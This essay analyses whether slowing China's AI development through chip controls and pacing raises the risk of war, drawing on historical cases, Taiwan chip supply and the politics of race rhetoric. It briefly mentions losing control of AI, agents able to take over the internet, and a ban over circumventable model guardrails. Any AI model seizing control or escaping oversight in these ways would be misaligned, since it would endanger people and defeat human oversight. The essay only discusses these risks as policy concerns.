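The United States wanted to restrain Japan, but Japan's leaders concluded that their chances would only get worse. Although several of them doubted that Japan could win a long war, they attacked Pearl Harbor in December and then seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Japan surrendered in 1945 after losing about three million people. Mueller cites Japan's desperation and thinks Chinese leaders might feel something similar if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

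Restricting China's access to chips is less likely to lead to war than cutting off Japan's oil was. Japan's ships burned fuel that it couldn't replace, while the chips China already has will keep working for years, and China makes some of its own. A navy also can't operate without oil, but a country with fewer AI chips can still develop AI more slowly.

American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. In July 1963 President John F. Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study the following April concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike in September 1964.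 China tested its first bomb on 16 October, although American intelligence had expected in August that there would be no test before the end of the year.

The United States and China didn't go to war over China's bomb, and in 1972 President Richard Nixon visited Beijing. U.S. officials had in effect judged that their chances in a later war would be nearly as good as in an immediate one, and they were right. Anyone who thinks AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage will expect the chances of the country that falls behind to decline more steeply.

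In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Defenders of the raid give it some of the credit for Iraq having no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who drew on Iraqi sources, found in 2011 that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material. The attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and far more determined weapons programme based on enriching uranium. Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War stopped it.

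Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor closed one route to a bomb and sped up Iraq's work on another, much as a harsh chip ban might speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. The raid is weaker evidence about the risk of war, because Iraq was already fighting Iran and had no nuclear weapons to use in retaliation against Israel.

### Reasons to doubt a preventive war

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of an American race to superintelligence. The United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. On the second, they give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war:

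- Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and leaders without evidence or experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.
- An attack might not work. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme.
- The leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research.

They don't think these reasons settle the matter. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. The first reason also weakens as AI becomes more powerful. The warning in *Qiushi* suggests that some people in Beijing already take the possibility seriously.

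War could also start without a preventive attack. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so the two sides might judge the balance of power differently and both enter a war expecting to win. One could start a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. A weaker state might also let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union nearly did with its "dead hand" system.

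Fearon thinks the fear of falling behind is exaggerated. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same moment, with a plan nobody could test in advance. The defender could add decoys and move its weapons at random. Even if missile defences became perfect, the defender could deliver bombs another way. Russia has developed a long-range nuclear torpedo partly because it worried about American defences.

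He points to North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet is quite safe from invasion because of its nuclear weapons. If he is right, China's later chances would not fall to anything like 10%, even if America built AGI first. That would remove most of Beijing's reason to attack. It would also remove much of Washington's reason to accept large sacrifices to slow China, since building AGI first would not give China that kind of power over the United States either.

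The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues the opposite, that a large enough gap in AI could threaten a country's ability to retaliate. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a rival's fear of a first strike could cause a war even if the strike were technically impossible. Fearon himself accepts that shorter timelines could cause more panic, and that even a modest improvement in the odds of a first strike could make both sides quicker to shoot in a crisis.

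These arguments suggest that the present controls add only a little to the risk of war. In the earlier break-even example, a chip ban stopped being worthwhile if it raised the chance of an equally bad disaster by more than six percentage points, and delaying China by a few months probably adds far less than that. But someone who thinks a nuclear war would be three times as bad as losing to China should accept an increase of no more than two points. A measure that left China years behind just before AGI could plausibly exceed that limit.

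### Would a faster race be safer?

In Kreps and colleagues, the Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they would be fighting over. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten the dangerous period if governments could follow one another's progress.

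Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would unfold and how a rival would probably interpret their actions. If both sides' systems made similar forecasts, their leaders would be less likely to misjudge each other. She proposes separate national systems with shared standards for testing and reporting, since neither country would accept a shared system run by the United Nations.

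If she is right, slowing a rival is dangerous because it keeps both countries in the uncertain period for longer, even if it doesn't anger the rival. Controls can also make a rival harder to watch, as the rule on rented chips may do.

Kreps's argument requires openness as well as speed, though, and the two don't often go together. She assumes that outsiders can see test results, the size of training runs and other signs of capability. American laboratories already hide their strongest models for months. She admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up when its rival doesn't.

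A deeper problem is that she addresses only one of Fearon's two causes of war. Better forecasts would help states that misjudge each other, but not the weakening state in the example, which fights because it knows exactly what will happen. A faster shift in power makes that state's position worse, because Powell's condition for war is a shift too large and too fast for the two sides to bargain around.

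Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues against speed in the same volume. He notes that the superpowers took years to develop the ideas and hotlines that kept the Cold War fairly stable, while AI could change the strategic position in weeks or months. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010.

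Their forecasts explain some of the disagreement. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so she is comparing a quick race with decades of uncertainty. Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On his forecast the uncertain period is already short, and hurrying would shorten it only a little.

### Taiwan and the supply of chips

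If a dispute over AI led to war, the war would most likely start around Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. The Heritage Foundation (2026) reports on an exercise in which 15 academics, officers, congressional staff and think-tank experts played out a US-China conflict. From the exercise and later AI simulations, it concluded that a conventional war over Taiwan could lead to a limited nuclear one.

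Chip controls reduce what Beijing would lose by attacking Taiwan, and in the example, having less to lose makes war more likely. Taiwanese factories make Nvidia's best chips, so a war would interrupt China's supply along with everyone else's, but China would lose less if it were already allowed to buy fewer of them. The effect is probably modest so far, because Chinese companies still depend heavily on American-designed chips and China would lose far more in trade than in computing power. Beijing has also reduced this dependence itself by keeping out Nvidia's H200.

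A blockade would also be Beijing's most powerful way to slow American AI, because American laboratories depend on Taiwan for new chips. Like other slowing measures, it would take time to work, since American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. It could hardly delay an American AGI due within a year, but it could considerably delay one due in four or five years. A Chinese government worried mainly about American AI would therefore have more reason to move against Taiwan if it thought AGI was several years away rather than imminent.

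China would gain much less by capturing Taiwan's chip factories than Japan gained from the oil fields it took in the Dutch East Indies. Chip factories depend on foreign machines, spare parts, software and engineers, and would soon stop without them. China could keep the chips from America, but it would get few for itself.

Fearon notes that the first country to use AGI for targeting could seize disputed territory more easily, for example if China used it to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Denying China chips might therefore help to deter an invasion, whatever happens in the race between laboratories. Fearon thinks the defender would have the advantage if both sides had such systems. If so, the danger is greatest while only one side has them.

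Building chip factories in America would make a blockade of Taiwan less effective, but it could also make America less willing to fight for the island. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker. Beijing wanted Taiwan long before anyone built AI chips there, but to the extent that America's interest in the island is its chips, each factory that opens in Arizona reduces the risk America would accept to defend it.

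Moving chip production to the United States takes years. Until enough American factories are running, Beijing can threaten American AI through Taiwan, but it knows this leverage will shrink, so it is again in the position of a state that expects to weaken. No public evidence shows that chips determine when or whether China would attack. But if Washington wants to reduce the danger, it should avoid announcing a drastic new control on Chinese AI while its own labs still depend on Taiwan.

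## What making the argument costs

Slowing a rival costs money, invites retaliation and may add to the risk of war. Arguing in public that a rival must be slowed has separate drawbacks. A government can slow a rival while saying little about why. Axios reporters quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* found that President Biden's officials talked publicly about ethics, misinformation and job losses, but in private explained every move as a way to keep China from getting ahead. Advocates outside government may make the case for years without winning a restriction, and so cause whatever harm the argument does without slowing the rival.

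In an early account of these costs, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that talk of a race, as well as a real one, could make conflict more likely and encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance. According to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which builds on their paper, even an imagined race makes cooperation and dialogue less likely.

Eight years later, the fear about governance has the most evidence behind it. Companies have also weakened some safety promises by tying them to what rivals do, though real competition explains that at least as well as rhetoric does. The United States and China have not fought, and in September they agreed to an AI dialogue and a channel for handling incidents.

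### Against safety rules at home

People who want to slow China place great value on a few months. An opponent of regulation can do the same with the month an American company would lose to a safety test. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the Regulation Sacrifice, the view that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doesn't dispute that states compete over AI. But he thinks dropping the rules would make a country safer only if a lead lasted, rules slowed companies a great deal, and speed without safeguards improved security overall, and he rejects all three claims.

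His evidence against the first is that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But a small gap in scores can still mean months of progress. Against the second, he argues that good rules often help innovation, but much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation. Astral Codex Ten's estimate that ordinary safety rules cost 1 or 2% is a better reason to doubt that they would make a country lose a race.

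His third point is the most persuasive. If nobody screens orders for synthetic DNA or tests models for dangerous abilities, more groups will be able to make biological weapons, whichever country has the best models. But this is a much stronger argument for rules that cause little delay than for Amodei's pacing, which is designed to slow development by months.

American companies used the China argument against regulation long before Amodei's essay. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would let China take the lead. The next year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which never became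 law. Its supporters had called it necessary to beat China. Responsible Statecraft reports that Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, says policymakers who favour regulation change their minds when he mentions China, though he has an interest in believing this.

President Trump gave the clearest recent example on 21 May 2026, when he called off an executive order hours before he was due to sign it. Under the draft, companies would have volunteered their models for government review 14 to 90 days before release, according to a New York Times report cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Trump said America was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

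Competition with China may not have been the whole reason for the delay. The Standard's *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) cites a Semafor report that Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks had pushed for it. Some of Nextgov's sources in *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives couldn't attend. Less than two weeks later, Trump issued an order asking companies for up to 30 days of review, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. So the China argument briefly delayed a voluntary rule and may have helped cut its maximum review period by two-thirds.

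It also didn't stop Washington from acting against a leading American company. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks in June because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity guardrails. The White House used export control law because there was no law specific to AI safety.

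Administration officials still talk as if any loss of speed were dangerous. In a clip played in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". After Amodei's September essay, Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

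Amodei's defenders can reply that opponents of regulation already had this argument and would use it whatever he said. Trump also doesn't believe in the danger. He told Huang in a phone call that robots were "not going to be taking over the world", so he would probably oppose a slowdown even if China had no AI industry. The argument doesn't persuade everyone permanently either. Senator Ted Cruz chaired a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race". But in September 2026 he was discussing legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", as Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development* reports.

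Amodei's support makes the argument more respectable, though. Legislators can more easily discount the claim that months matter when it comes from a company lobbyist than when it comes from someone asking them to regulate his own company.

### How the argument sounds in Beijing

An export control looks much the same to Beijing whatever Washington's motive, so Chinese officials judge that motive by the public arguments. Amodei wrote that his measures would slow China and widen America's lead, and China's commerce ministry responded within two days, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

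The state newspaper Global Times counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. One expert it interviewed called Amodei's rhetoric hostile and groundless. Another, Liu Shaoshan, a former colleague of Amodei, said that when a company persuades people that AI will decide the future of civilisation, they see the company as "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises.

These reactions were angry, but none of the quoted experts urged China to speed up. The newspaper called for cooperation on safety and praised China's open models. An English-language state newspaper has good reason to present China as the cooperative side, so its coverage is poor evidence of what officials think. The two governments' actions are better evidence. They announced their AI dialogue less than two weeks after the essay, which suggests that the essay did little immediate damage.

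Over a longer period, race talk can alarm a rival and give it a reason to spend more. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. Defence companies used it to argue for more military AI, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though progress in AI would have raised the budget even without the plan.

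Critics claim that talk of an "AI cold war" produces self-reinforcing militarisation, according to a review of academic and policy writing by He and Heeks. Such talk can also make cooperation look disloyal. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI this spring, on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

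The usual reply is that China's plans follow its own needs. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years, and that its current plan fits what it imagined six years ago. Chinese officials can also read the export rules, so Amodei could hardly have hidden them by saying less.

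This works well for chips but less well for AGI. An export rule gives Chinese leaders no evidence that AGI is close or that whoever owns it will dominate everyone else, and they may not believe either claim. The Americans trying to convince Congress are the people best placed to convince them. If these advocates convince both governments, China will have more reason to build AGI quickly and to fear America building it.

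### A lead that is never long enough

Amodei wants a longer lead so that American companies can slow down without falling behind. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued in December that the lead may never seem long enough. She thinks Americans judge how far ahead they need to be by how threatening China looks, and that they see threats almost everywhere.

She lists six beliefs that make people think China is winning or about to catch up, and calls them the "but China" bundle. Three of them are about what goes into AI.

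| Supposed Chinese advantage | Qian's answer |
|---|---|
| Talent | Chinese-origin researchers were 35.7% of the top AI researchers in America in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do. |
| Electricity | Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power, and extra power can't replace missing chips. |
| Data | Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and Chinese laboratories still buy specialised training data. |

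The other three beliefs concern what happens after a model is built: selling it, getting people to use openly released models, and spreading AI through the economy. People who hold them accept that America has the best models but think China is better at something else. They conclude that America must not give up any of its lead in models, the one advantage it has.

Qian thinks people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities, and a few examples for the whole picture. Her answers about talent and electricity are convincing over the year or two that a slowdown might last. The belief about spreading AI through the economy is harder to dismiss, because in Ding's theory that spread is the main source of national power. But it is a poor reason to refuse pacing, because hospitals and factories could keep adopting existing models while laboratories slowed work on new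 ones.

The argument for slowing China can make this problem worse. Suppose officials will accept a slowdown only if it leaves a margin of at least *R* months. With a lead of *L* months and a delay of *d* months imposed on China, the longest slowdown they will accept is

*L* + *d* − *R*.

If the lead is 6.5 months and officials want a margin of three, they will accept 3.5 months of pacing. A control that delays China by six months raises that to 9.5. But if the campaign for the control frightens officials into wanting a 12-month margin, they will accept only half a month, less than before the control existed.

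Sacks's remark that every month counts already shows some of this. In *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with the head of Concordia AI, the host reports that many policy discussions at a conference in Berkeley, some with technical staff from leading laboratories, started from the assumption that China would never slow down.

Yet laboratories have slowed without waiting for a longer lead. OpenAI paused some training in August and September, and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. A proponent of controls could also answer Qian's question by naming a figure in advance. If Amodei said that American companies should start to slow once government testers estimated that China was eight months behind, his critics could hold him to it. Without a figure, they can reasonably suspect that companies will keep postponing the slowdown.

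### Who gains

Companies that ask governments to restrict their competitors stand to profit from the restrictions. Transformer gives several examples. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, and cited the need to beat China even when asking for looser copyright rules on training data. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 while warning about Chinese AI. After writing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, now worth over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

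Companies with opposite interests cite the same rival, China, to support their positions. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI executives privately warned Washington this summer that Chinese companies were catching up by distilling American models. In July, amid talk of banning open models, Nvidia's Jensen Huang published an open letter saying American leadership depended on them. Anthropic competes with these free models, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run them.

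Amodei's critics agree that he is acting out of self-interest but disagree about what he stands to gain. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thinks the rules would protect established companies from newer ones, and says fear of lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack is another motive for slowing down. A Tsinghua University academic told Global Times that Anthropic wanted protection from Chinese open models.

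Some people held this view before they could profit from it. Tarun Chhabra helped establish the 2022 chip controls before he argued for tighter ones on Anthropic's behalf. Critics of the race story also have funders. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has close links to Anthropic and has also funded RAND and CSET, two research organisations that helped shape Biden's policy.

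A better test is whether advocates also ask for measures that would hurt them. Amodei asks for a pacing law, which would slow Anthropic. Chip controls do the company little harm, because it buys chips rather than selling them. If Congress passes only the controls, Anthropic will get just the part of his programme that suits it, even if he sincerely wants the rest.

### When the forecast fails

Someone who says that China must be slowed because AGI is two years away will look foolish if it doesn't arrive by then. Transformer reports that during the Biden years many policymakers came to believe that AGI was imminent and that whoever built it would gain lasting dominance, and that these ideas supported the strategy of restricting chips. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, has since called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Officials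 who agree with him have less reason to restrict chip sales to China, and the administration later approved sales of the H200, though Nvidia's lobbying probably mattered as much.

Krishnan's remark is only one official's opinion, and it was premature if Amodei is right that AI now speeds up its own development. But people can stop listening to a warning even if it wasn't wrong. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2028, there is still an 80% chance that the date will pass without it, and opponents will then say that the forecaster cried wolf.

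Success causes a similar problem. If export controls delay a Chinese AGI from 2029 to 2032, people in 2030 will remember that hawks predicted one by 2029, and the delay will make the controls look unnecessary.

Another test comes next September, the end of the period in which Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents could become able to take over the internet. If nothing happens by then, that won't prove him wrong, because he was describing what agents could do and not what they would do, but few politicians will make that distinction.

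Proponents can protect themselves by giving probabilities instead of dates, basing the case for controls on the chance of early AGI, and saying beforehand what would change their minds. Few people do this, probably because it makes their speeches duller.

### Whether race talk changes minds

No experiment seems to have tested whether a message about racing China changes people's views on AI rules compared with a neutral message, though one may exist. Two recent surveys cover related topics but don't test this.

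*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds support for regulating AI in all seven countries it covers, with the highest support in China, Britain and the United States. Support doesn't depend on political ideology or trust in government. So years of talk about an AI race have not turned the American public against regulation, although support might have been higher without that talk.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. People who saw AI as risky were more likely to support military AI, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Perhaps some of them want their own side to have a dangerous technology first. If so, warnings about AI could increase support for an arms race, but the survey shows only a correlation.

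If talk of an AI race with China works, it probably works mainly on politicians. A China specialist at the think tank New America told Transformer that attaching the word China to anything gets it done in Washington. Lobbyists who keep paying for advertisements that use the argument presumably agree.

### What silence would cost

If AGI is close and China would misuse it, keeping quiet to avoid these harms could be the worse mistake. Congress can't pass stricter controls unless someone explains why it should. An administration could act without Congress and give other reasons, as Biden's officials partly did, but voters then couldn't judge a policy that might affect the risk of war.

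Amodei also had to address China if he wanted anyone to listen to him about pacing, because the first objection to any American slowdown is that China won't slow down. The export controls were his answer, and without one his proposal would have been easier to dismiss. Trump dismissed it anyway, though Altman pledged within a day to match its commitment on embedded evaluators. But neither of Amodei's main reasons for speaking out, as reported in Business Day's *Trump dismisses 'very negative forces' warning over AI risks* (2026), concerned China, so the essay's success with other companies doesn't show that its case against China was necessary.

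Whether speaking out is worthwhile depends partly on how likely a domestic safety law is to pass otherwise. In the earlier break-even example, a chip ban improved the chance of a good outcome by six percentage points. If a public campaign raises the ban's chance of passing by five points, it improves the chance of a good outcome by 5% of six points, or 0.3 of a point. Suppose a domestic safety law would do as much good as the ban. If the campaign also lowers that law's chance of passing by five points, the whole gain disappears. But if the law had only a 2% chance to begin with, the campaign can lower it by at most two points, which reduces the chance of a good outcome by 0.12 of a point.

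Amodei's proposed law probably had little chance in the Congress sitting when he published his September essay. The Congress that takes office in January, with Democrats controlling both houses, may be more willing to regulate AI companies. If it is, campaigning on the danger from China will put more at risk than it did this year.
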